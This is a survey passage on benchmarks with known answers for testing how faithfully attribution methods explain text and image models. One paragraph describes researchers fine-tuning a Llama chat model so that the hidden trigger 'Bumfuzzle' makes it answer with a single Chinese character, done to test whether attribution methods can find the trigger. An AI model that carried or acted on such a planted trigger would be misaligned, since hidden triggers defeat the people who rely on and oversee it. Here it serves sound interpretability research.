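Wilming and colleagues count a word as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. This definition can exclude inputs that the model needs. Suppose a model estimates how much flour is in a bowl from the weight of the full bowl and the weight of the empty bowl. If the empty bowl's weight is not associated with the amount of flour, the definition excludes it, even though the model has to subtract it from the full bowl's weight to get the right answer.

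The empty bowl's weight is a suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the target that helps a model cancel noise in another input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the same case in symbols. If *x₁* = *s* + *d* and *x₂* = *d*, where *s* is the signal and *d* is noise, a model recovers *s* by computing *x₁* − *x₂*. Both inputs get weights of the same size, although *x₂* contains only noise.

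Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show that the useless input can even get the larger weight. In their example, the label affects only *x₁*, and both inputs contain noise with standard deviations *σ₁* and *σ₂* and correlation *c*. For the best linear model:

weight of *x₂* ÷ weight of *x₁* = −*c* · *σ₁* / *σ₂*

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is about −1.01. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LRP, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP among the methods that assign importance to suppressors.

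They consider this a serious fault because it defeats the purposes of attributions. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who saw that age had a high score might wrongly conclude that age was a risk factor or that the model was faulty. An auditor could make a similar mistake about gender if a model used it only to correct another variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) therefore argues that an input should count as important only if it is associated with the target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that attribution methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders, which influence both the label and another input, creating a misleading association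 between them.

The opposing view is that a faithful explanation must show whatever the model uses. If someone entered the wrong weight for the empty bowl, the estimate would be wrong by the same amount, and a score of zero would hide the cause from anyone looking for the error.

Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" an input. If a cook moves the flour to a heavier bowl, both input weights rise and the estimate stays the same, so in that sense the model doesn't respond to the bowl. But the estimate does change when one input changes and the other is held fixed, and this is the kind of change that matters for faithfulness. The two sides are largely answering different questions. Association with the label is a good standard for deciding what the data show about a disease, but a poor one for deciding whether an attribution method has described a model correctly.

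The disagreement also affects text. In "He touches the heart of his Aunt", a classifier may have to recognise that "Aunt" isn't the subject to discount it. GECOBench counts any credit for "Aunt" as an error, because the word appears in all three versions of the sentence when only the subject words change. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues treat the uninformative articles as words that the classifier ignores, but it could use them to tell where one half of a review ends.

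Association also fails when words matter only in combination. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which two inputs together are informative about a target but neither is associated with it alone. The same is true of Bastings and colleagues' ordered pair. Both "#0" and "#1" appear in every planted review, and their order determines the label, so testing one word at a time for association would mark neither as important. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out such interactions.

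A benchmark builder can avoid most of the dispute by planting a single token. The token is associated with the label, and the paired training shows that the model uses it, so it is important under either definition. The builder inserts it at a random position in a random review, so the surrounding words are unrelated to it and have no noise to cancel. With natural sentences, a builder testing faithfulness should change each supposedly irrelevant word and check that the model's output stays nearly the same before penalising a method for highlighting that word.

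## Models whose rules are known in advance

When an attribution method ranks the expected word low, either the method is wrong or the model is using something else. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls this ambiguity the blame problem and argues that a ground truth avoids it only if it comes from a model people can already interpret. A planted shortcut reduces the doubt, but training still determines what the model learns. Some researchers therefore set the model's weights by hand so that it follows a chosen rule. Others train small models on artificial languages until only one rule seems able to explain their answers.

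### LSTMs with hand-set weights

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built LSTMs for tasks on strings of letters and brackets. In one task, the network decides whether a string contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", with the two letters in that order but not necessarily adjacent. The answer for "aacb" is yes, because both "a"s come before the "b". An attribution method should give non-zero scores to both "a"s and the "b", and zero to the "c".

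Hao built two networks for this task, and both are right on every string. The counter network keeps seven running totals. Four count the letters so far, and three count the "b"s, "c"s and "d"s that complete one of the pairs. After "aaabbc", the letter totals are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the pair totals are 2, 1 and 0. The network outputs yes if any pair total is above zero. The state network stores only its current state and the latest letter, and each new letter moves it to another state.

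None of the five methods Hao tested gave the expected scores in every case. On the counter network, LRP gave nothing to the first letter of a pair. Erasure and gradient times input gave zero to both "a"s in "aacb", because removing one still leaves the other to form the pair. On the state network, three methods scored only the last letter of the string, and the scores from integrated gradients showed no obvious pattern.

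Erasure failed on the state network because of its baseline, a vector of zeros that replaces the erased letter. This vector returns the network to its starting state, which removes the effect of every earlier letter. If the "c" in "aacb" is erased, only the "b" affects the network's answer, which changes to no, so the irrelevant "c" gets a score. That score correctly measures the effect of the zero vector, but in this network using a zero vector is not equivalent to leaving the letter out.

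Hao also ran a deletion test on 100 random strings. It removed the highest-scoring letter, recomputed the scores and repeated this until none of the four pairs remained. Any string of letters is a valid input here, so the usual objection that deletion damages the text doesn't apply. The table gives the average percentage of letters removed per string, where lower is better.

| Method | Counter network | State network |
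|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Erasure | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Gradient, sum of components | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random scores | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients scores close to the best possible on one network and close to random on the other, although the two networks give identical answers. A developer with a trained model doesn't know which kind of computation it uses, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that the method will work on another. The plain gradient did badly partly because Hao summed its components, which causes the same problem as averaging them did in Bastings and colleagues' test.

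### Why one score per word cannot describe an interaction

The repeated "a" is an example of an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a spam filter gives a score of 1 to a message containing "free" and "prize". The filter might require both words, accept either, or add half a point for each. The table shows the output of each filter and the resulting scores.

| Filter | Neither word | One word | Both words | Erasure, each word | Shapley value, each word | Interaction |
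|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Half a point each | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Shapley values come out at 0.5 for all three filters, so nobody could tell from them which rule the filter follows. Erasure does separate the filters, but it gives both words zero when either is enough. The last column needs a score for the pair:

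interaction = output with both − output with "free" only − output with "prize" only + output with neither

Methods that report only single-word scores must divide this joint effect among the words, and they do so differently. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) works through the function *x₁x₂²* + *x₃*, with all three inputs rising from 0 to 1. The term *x₁x₂²* contributes 1. Shapley values split this equally between *x₁* and *x₂*, while integrated gradients gives ⅓ to *x₁* and ⅔ to *x₂*. *Aumann-SHAP* treats the unequal split as correct and the equal one as biased. The unequal split makes sense for quantities that can rise gradually, but a word is either present or absent. For values of 0 and 1, *x₂²* equals *x₂*, so the unequal split depends on the model's behaviour at intermediate values that no text can produce.

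Pair scores have the same difficulty with three-word rules. If a filter requires three words together, the Shapley interaction index gives each of the three pairs ½, while the Shapley–Taylor index gives each ⅓ so that the total is 1. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley–Taylor index as a generalisation of ordinary Shapley values, to which it reduces for single words.

Whether two words interact can depend on whether the output is measured in probabilities or logits. Suppose the probability of spam is 0.5 with neither word, 0.99 with either one and 0.9999 with both. In probabilities the interaction is −0.48, but in logits each word adds 4.6 and the interaction is zero, so a designer has to choose the scale before writing down the right answer. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, planted known rules in 86 cases and tested five language models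 that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. For rules in which either word was enough, a form of KernelSHAP recovered the interacting pair in 57 to 82 per cent of cases using probabilities and 89 to 100 per cent using logits.

### Interaction scores on artificial languages

*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) tests methods that score interactions between pairs of input symbols. Small LSTMs were trained, rather than given hand-set weights, to separate valid strings from slightly altered ones, and reached 100 per cent accuracy on both training and test data. In the simplest language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same, and the altered strings change one of those two. A model can't get every answer right without comparing the first two symbols, so that pair should have the highest interaction score.

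Their other main language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as "[()]". Each bracket should interact most with its partner. The score is the partner's rank among the other symbols, scaled so that 1 is perfect and a random ranking gets about 0.5.

Five of the tested methods need a baseline. Group ablation removes both symbols in a pair and measures the drop in output. Archipelago keeps the pair and replaces everything else. The two Shapley indices average the interaction formula over different groups of the remaining symbols, and Integrated Hessians applies the integrated gradients method to itself. The columns give the baseline: zeros, samples of valid or altered strings, or the same brackets with round and square swapped.

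| Method | First two symbols: zeros | Valid strings | Altered strings | Brackets: zeros | Swapped type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

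The baseline matters more than the method in most of these results. Archipelago and Integrated Hessians each got a perfect score on the simpler language with one of the baselines, so Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that both methods consistently fail is too strong.

The bracket test also has a gap. Jumelet and Zuidema made each invalid string by changing a single bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type. A model could therefore reject every invalid string by counting, without matching any bracket to its partner. The perfect scores suggest that the LSTM did match them, but using the scores as evidence would be circular. Adding invalid strings such as "([)]", which has the right numbers in the wrong order, would close the gap. Even then, models with perfect accuracy could reach their answers in different ways. *Transformers are uninterpretable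 with myopic methods* (2023) reports transformers that handle nested brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy but whose attention patterns often don't match the expected solution.

Jumelet and Zuidema then used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically. Zeros had been a poor baseline for brackets, but here they gave the two Shapley indices their best results, about 0.74. Either the results on artificial languages don't carry over, or RoBERTa uses grammatical dependencies less than expected, and this experiment can't distinguish the two.

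The sentences have at most 14 tokens because computing exact Shapley interactions requires the model's output for every subset of the tokens, and 14 tokens have 16,384 subsets. *SPEX* (2025) estimates interactions for much longer inputs. One of its tests checks whether the method finds groups of sentences that people marked as jointly answering a question. This tests whether the explanations are plausible to people, not whether they describe the model correctly, since the model may have used other sentences.

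### Unit tests for attribution methods

A unit test in software checks one small piece of behaviour. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to attributions in *XAI-Units*, pairing artificial datasets with small networks whose weights they set themselves. They tried several attribution methods on each network, and on a trained network for comparison. Most of the tests use tables of numbers.

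The table gives the mean squared difference from the expected scores on the hand-set networks, so 0 is perfect. In the conflict test, one feature cancels another. In the interaction test, a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a numerical feature. In the meaningful-zero test, a value of zero affects the output, as a heart rate of zero would affect a diagnosis. DeepLIFT, a decomposition method, compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input.

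| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | Meaningful zero | All needed | Any is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| LIME (linear) | 0 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
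| Shapley values by sampling | 0 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Some of these errors are real defects. In the conflict test, the gradient-based methods give zero to both features when one cancels the other, because the gradient vanishes, even though removing the cancelling feature would change the output. KernelSHAP's errors on the last two tests also look real. Too few altered copies is a more likely cause than its linear model, which Lee and colleagues blame. With enough copies, KernelSHAP reproduces Shapley values exactly, even for a non-linear network, and sampling estimates the same values with an error of only 0.010.

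Other errors depend on which answer the test treats as correct. Suppose a credit model multiplies salary by 2 for young clients and by 5 for old ones, so an old client with a salary of 3 gets a score of 15. Lee and colleagues' formula for the interaction test assigns all 15 to salary and nothing to age, because age makes no difference to someone with no salary. Shapley values, with a young client on no salary as the baseline, assign 10.5 to salary and 4.5 to age. This division is just as defensible, but the test counts it as an error. A unit test can show that a method is defective only where the reasonable ways of dividing a model's output among its inputs agree.

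The tests also exposed a problem with the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used library. In one test, some features add the same amount to every logit and so can't affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these features zero attribution, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the probabilities instead of the logits, as in the original design. Applying the step to the logits reduced the error to 0.

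Their only text test is closer to a planted shortcut than to a hand-built model. They trained a small Llama chat model to answer with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained "Bumfuzzle", and to reply normally otherwise. They trained a second version more aggressively, which cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 50 to 8 per cent. Both versions responded to the trigger every time. The table gives the trigger's share of the positive attribution.

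| Method | Ordinary version | Aggressively trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order on both versions, but the low scores on the ordinary version are hard to attribute to the methods alone. Erasure's score of 0.078 means that removing other words also changed the output, and together these changes were larger than the effect of removing the trigger. The label marks all those other words as irrelevant, which seems wrong for this model. The label fits the aggressively trained version better, but that version is much less like a chatbot anyone would use.

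### Why designing the data is not enough

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, use a small example to show that a trained model can ignore what its designers intended. They trained an image classifier on two pictures, one with a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the other with circles in similar positions. The classifier learned to tell the pictures apart perfectly. It was still always right when shown only the edge shapes, but with only the central shapes its accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as guessing. A benchmark that marked both shapes as ground truth would have penalised an explanation method for correctly leaving out the central one.

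This case is extreme because the classifier was trained on only two pictures, and it didn't need both shapes to tell them apart. Planting a single token avoids this problem, but when a text contains duplicate clues, such as the two words in "these keys", accuracy doesn't measure which of them a model uses.

Zhang and colleagues therefore designed the network too. Their main network has 17 layers with hand-set weights and finds the most common foreground colour in an image by counting pixels. Integrated gradients failed their test with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a nearly black grey.

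Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check ordinary perturbation tests. The network normally ignores unfamiliar colours. To imitate the erratic reactions of trained models, they added units that respond to any unfamiliar colour and connected them at random to the rest of the network. They then ranked attribution methods by each of three perturbation tests and measured how well each ranking correlated with the one from the known answers. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings have the same order.

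| Perturbation test | Unfamiliar colours ignored | Unpredictable reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (adds pixels in order of score) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (removes pixels in order of score) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (removes random sets of pixels) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

This supports the objection that deletion tests partly measure a model's reaction to strange input. The researchers chose the random connections themselves, so the size of the drop may not apply to language models. Even in the first column, where strange colours had no effect, insertion agreed only moderately with the truth.

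### What a failure on a simple model is worth

Hand-built models differ from trained ones in ways that can make explanation methods fail. LSTMs have gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much information passes through, and Hao set them almost exactly to 1. In a task that asks whether a string has more "a"s than "b"s, LRP then gave a score of zero to every letter in an opening stretch with equal numbers of each. When Hao lowered the gates to 0.982, this happened in only 0.2 per cent of 1,000 strings, compared with 99.8 per cent at the most extreme setting tested, but the network's accuracy fell to 90.1 per cent. At 0.999 the network was always right and LRP still failed in 22 per cent of strings, so the unnatural weights explain much of the problem but not all of it.

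Lee and colleagues found a similar effect in their conflict test. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-set network but only 0.060 on the trained one, possibly because training had spread the conflict over many units. *Tracr* (2023) describes a tool that turns short programs into transformer weights, and warns that results on such models may not generalise. A method could look better than it is on compiled models because they are simpler than trained ones, or worse because they may lack features it relies on in trained models.

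Zhang and colleagues reply that if a method fails under controlled conditions, people shouldn't trust it elsewhere. The conflict test shows that this goes too far as a prediction about any particular trained model. Their formal claim is narrower. If a method's supporters say that it reaches some level of faithfulness on every model of a certain kind, one model on which it falls short refutes that claim, but no number of successes proves it.

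The reply is strongest when the cause of the failure is known. The fault in Captum was worth fixing whatever model people use, and erasure will miss duplicate clues in any model where either clue alone is enough. A failure caused by vanishing gradients matters only if the real model has them too. Developers can check for this by replacing a word that has a gradient near zero with another suitable word. If the output changes a lot, they shouldn't use gradient scores to conclude that the word doesn't matter.

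## Rewritten texts with measured effects on the model

Researchers know the correct explanation of a hand-built model from its rules, but people don't use such models for practical tasks such as screening job applications. To test explanations of a model that people do use, researchers can change one property of a text, such as whether a reviewer liked the food, and run the model on both versions. They treat the difference in output as the true effect of the change. An explanation method then has to predict that difference without seeing the second version.

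Researchers call these properties concepts. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, measure the *individual causal concept effect* of changing a concept *C* from *c* to *c′* as:

effect = *f*(text with *C* = *c′*) − *f*(text with *C* = *c*)

Here *f* is the list of probabilities the model gives to the possible labels. Strictly, the first term should be an average over all the texts the same person might have written if only that concept had been different. In practice, it uses just one rewritten text.

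Suppose a classifier reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and gives probabilities of 0.1 for negative, 0.3 for neutral and 0.6 for positive. If "excellent lobster" becomes "terrible lobster", the probabilities change to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The effect of the change in food is the difference, (0.4, 0.1, −0.5).

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

CEBaB starts from 2,299 restaurant reviews on OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited them to change only the description of the food, service, ambience or noise, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each of these concepts in each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99 per cent of the edits, the majority label matched the editor's goal.

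A label measured in this way describes the model's behavior even where it differs from people's. Changing the described service from bad to good raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised the ratings predicted by a BERT classifier by 1.42, so a faithful explanation of BERT should report the larger effect.

However, the workers' checks could confirm only that the intended concept had changed, and some edits changed much more. In one pair, the editing reversed the reviewer's whole opinion. The edit meant to make the ambience negative read "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!", and the one meant to leave it unknown read "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three of the five workers agreed that the second doesn't reveal the ambience, so it passed. But the majority ratings were one star for the first and five for the second, a difference of four stars, while the average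 effect of removing bad ambience was 0.91 stars.

Abraham and colleagues compared six explanation methods with a simple matching baseline. To estimate the effect of making the food terrible, for example, the baseline finds a different review with terrible food and the same labels for service, ambience and noise. It subtracts the model's output on the original review from its output on the matched one. This baseline did best overall. The only methods that equalled it on any measure were INLP, which removes information about a concept from the model's internal vectors, and S-Learner, which predicts the model's output from the four concept labels.

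The comparison favoured the baseline, because it had access to the concept's new value and to predicted labels for the other concepts. Four of the six methods had neither. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that those methods explain the model inaccurately, though a user would still get better estimates from the baseline.

### Texts generated from a causal graph

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the human editors with a set of equations and a language model. The procedure has four steps:

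1. Draw a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, and write an equation for each concept.
2. Draw random values for the concepts. Add a template, which sets the structure of the text, and a persona, which supplies background facts such as the writer's hobbies.
3. Have GPT-4o write a text from all of this, with its temperature at zero so that it always chooses the most probable next token.
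4. Change one concept and recalculate every concept that depends on it, with the same random noise. Have GPT-4o write a new text from the same template and persona.

The recalculation in step 4 matters a great deal. In the data on job applicants, the equation for education is:

education = 0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise

The result is rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). For a white woman aged 33 to 44, race is 2, age group is 1 and gender is 0. With noise of 0.2, the sum is 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing gender to male (1) raises the sum to 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The measured effect of gender therefore includes the effect of a higher degree.

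Toker and colleagues don't claim that these equations describe the world. They need only a process in which they can change one concept exactly and calculate the consequences. They built three datasets, with texts of 311 to 351 words on average:

- **Disease detection:** 932 pairs of posts to a medical forum. The model has to decide whether the writer has migraine, sinusitis or influenza.
- **CV screening:** 998 pairs of personal statements. The model rates the applicant's quality on three levels.
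- **Workplace violence:** 1,317 pairs of interviews between a nurse and a personnel officer. The model predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

*Error distance* measures how far an explanation's estimate is from the measured effect. It is the average of the straight-line distance, the difference in length, and the cosine distance, which compares only directions. In the lobster example, the measured effect was (0.4, 0.1, −0.5). An estimate of exactly half this effect, (0.2, 0.05, −0.25), would have a straight-line distance of 0.32, a difference in length of 0.32, and a cosine distance of 0, so its error distance would be 0.22.

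Many explanation methods give scores on an arbitrary scale, so a large gap between a score and the true effect may mean only that the units differ. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with *order-faithfulness*, which requires that if an explanation ranks one concept above another, the higher-ranked concept has the larger true effect.

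Suppose making the waiter friendly has a measured effect of (−0.05, −0.2, 0.25), and the explanation's estimate is (−0.1, 0.1, 0). Subtracting the waiter's effect from the lobster's gives (0.45, 0.3, −0.75) for the measured effects and (0.3, −0.05, −0.25) for the estimates. The signs agree for two of the three labels, so order-faithfulness is 0.67. Random estimates would score about 0.5 if there were no ties.

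### Which explanation methods did best

Toker and colleagues explained five models. DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 had been fine-tuned on 1,500 of the generated texts for each task, while GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 were given only instructions. The table gives the error distance averaged over all five models, then order-faithfulness for each model. All figures are averages over the three datasets.

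| Method | Error distance | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned DeBERTa vectors | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Matching, predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Matching, general sentence vectors | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
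| Matching, original DeBERTa vectors | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.49 |

All the matching methods find the three most similar texts that have the new value of the concept, but they measure similarity differently. The best one uses the internal vectors of a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the same task. It has a large lead when the explained model is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, but leads by only 0.02 on GPT-4o and 0.01 on Llama. Much of its success may therefore come from using a model similar to the one it explains. A method that erases concepts from a model's vectors scored 0.46, but was tested only on disease detection.

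The last row reverses an earlier result by Gat and colleagues, who found that rewriting by a language model gave the best explanations on CEBaB, ahead of matching. Toker and colleagues argue that this happened because language models edit short reviews much as people do, so CEBaB tests how well a method imitates human editing. This criticism goes too far, since the model's response to a human edit is still a real response. A simpler cause of the reversal is that a Gemini rewrite matches LIBERTy's second version of a text only if it changes the degree along with the applicant's gender, and this link comes from an equation Gemini was not given. The matching methods instead choose from texts that the same equations and the same writer produced.

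Toker and colleagues also tried four prompts for Gemini on the CV data and used the one they describe as best. In their results, another prompt had a slightly higher order-faithfulness (0.58 instead of 0.54), but using it would not have closed the gap.

### How strongly the models responded

The same pairs show how sensitive each model is to each concept. Toker and colleagues sum the absolute changes in probability across all labels, so a score of 0 means no change and 2 is the maximum. The last row of the table gives the effect in the equations that generated the data.

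| Model | Violence: race | Violence: gender | Violence: department | Violence: years as nurse | CV: race | CV: gender | CV: experience | CV: certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| T5 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
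| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Equations | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.23 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to avoid bias. GPT-4o does respond to gender much less than the equations do in both datasets. But it is the only proprietary model they tested, and it also responds weakly to certificates and years as a nurse. It was not trained on these data, so it could not have learned how much any concept was supposed to matter.

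GPT-4o's response to race in the violence data is the largest of any model and exceeds the true effect. In the equations, a one-step change in race raises the violence score by about 0.2 through the nurse's department and lowers it by 0.2 directly, so the two effects roughly cancel. GPT-4o responds strongly to the department but wouldn't have learned the direct effect, because the designers chose it. This could explain its large measured response to race, even if it doesn't respond to any word about race.

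### Why the counterfactuals are "silver"

A counterfactual text shows what the writer would have written if one concept had been different. Toker and colleagues consider their counterfactuals exact within their process, because the noise, persona and template stay fixed and GPT-4o generates text without randomness. They call the texts "silver" instead of "gold" because both the process and the texts are synthetic.

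Even at a temperature of zero, which makes its output repeatable, GPT-4o can change more of a text than the intended concept. In one pair of personal statements, only socioeconomic background was meant to change, from low to medium, but GPT-4o also added that the applicant led teams and boosted brand visibility. A model that ignored socioeconomic background might still rate the new version higher.

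Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts. They found 94 per cent of the intended concept values overall but only 85 per cent in the personal statements, so GPT-4o sometimes leaves out the concept it was supposed to change. The annotators also rated how plausibly the same person could have written both versions in parallel worlds. The pairs averaged 4.44 out of 5, but the applicant's extra achievements would easily pass this test.

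In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) offer a way to detect unintended changes in rewritten texts. They study reward models, which score chatbots' responses during training, and they found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors when asked to change something else. They rewrite each text twice, first to change a concept and then to change it back. The double rewrites scored differently from the originals, which shows that rewriting had changed more than the concept.

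The double rewrite also helps correct for unintended changes. Suppose a negative review with typing errors scores 2.0, its positive rewrite scores 3.5, and the version rewritten back to negative scores 2.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a sentiment effect of 1.5. Comparing the two rewrites, both free of typing errors, gives 0.9. This correction works if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect adds to that of the concept. Even then, their effects cancel only on average, so the correction is better suited to claims about a whole dataset than to labelling a single test item.

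In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 per cent of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1 per cent. They therefore propose comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style in medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

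The same approach did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. Yang and colleagues also found that counting changed answers is a weak test, because it misses changes such as a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85. Comparing the probabilities detects much smaller effects.

LIBERTy needs a control of this kind. GPT-4o could write each text again from the same concept values with slightly reworded instructions, and the change in a model's output would show how much of the measured effect comes from incidental wording. This is urgent because Llama's scores in the violence data lie between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, as one would expect if Llama were responding to the rewriting and not to the concepts.

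### Using measured effects to test word scores

LIBERTy's labels cannot be used directly to grade attributions, because a concept such as gender has no fixed set of words. In one pair of interviews, changing the nurse from male to female also moved her from psychiatry to intensive care, removed the name "James" and reworded most of the answers. The measured effect is that of all these changes combined, and the data don't show how much each word contributed. The ranking of methods doesn't apply to attributions either, since matching produces no word scores.

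Some of CEBaB's edits are small enough to use. One adds "above" before "average" in "The food was average, but the service was terrible", which raised the majority rating from two stars to three. A benchmark builder could measure how much this edit changes the model's output, compare that with the effect of harmless rewordings of the same size, and keep the pair if the difference is clear. The label should cover the whole phrase "above average", because crediting only one of the two words would be arbitrary. Many other pairs are unsuitable because editors often had to rewrite most of a review.

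Order-faithfulness can also apply to words. If replacing one word changes the output by 0.5 and replacing another changes it by 0.1, an attribution method should usually rank the first word higher. But the measured effect depends on the replacement. "Excellent" may seem very important if it is replaced with "terrible" and unimportant if it is replaced with "superb", while an attribution method gives it one score, relative to the method's own baseline. The comparison is fair only if the benchmark's builder chooses all replacements the same way, for example by always using a neutral word, and ignores pairs of words whose effects are nearly equal. Erasure would still have an advantage, as it does in deletion tests.

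## Ground-truth tests for images, graphs, model components and training data

Researchers also use attribution methods to score the pixels of an image, the nodes of a graph, the parts of a model and its training documents. All four areas have tests with known answers, and the designers of these tests ran into problems that will also arise with text perturbations. One of the most common is redundant evidence, where an input contains more than one clue that is enough on its own and the model may have used any of them.

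### Generated scenes and questions

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tested explanations of a model that answers questions about pictures. A program places 3 to 10 solids, such as cubes and spheres, at random on a plain grey surface and builds each question from a series of steps. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the steps are to find the only tiny cyan sphere and read off its material, which gives both the answer and the object that determines it. The dataset has 10,000 images, 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex ones.

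Different questions about the same picture have different relevant objects, so a method can't succeed by always highlighting the largest one. A text benchmark could similarly use different continuations of the same sentence. For example, "The red box holds a coin and the blue box holds a key" could be followed by "The red box holds a" or "The blue box holds a". The evidence would be "coin" for the first continuation and "key" for the second.

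Which objects to mark is less clear for the complex questions. One example question is about the objects that are the same size as the shiny sphere. The narrow label marks only the sphere, and the middle one adds the other small objects. The wide label also adds every shiny object, because the program has to process these to find the sphere. The table gives the share of the total score that falls on the marked objects. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. Grad-CAM scores coarse regions in a late layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

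| Method | Simple questions, target object | Complex, narrow label | Complex, middle label | Complex, wide label | Complex, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
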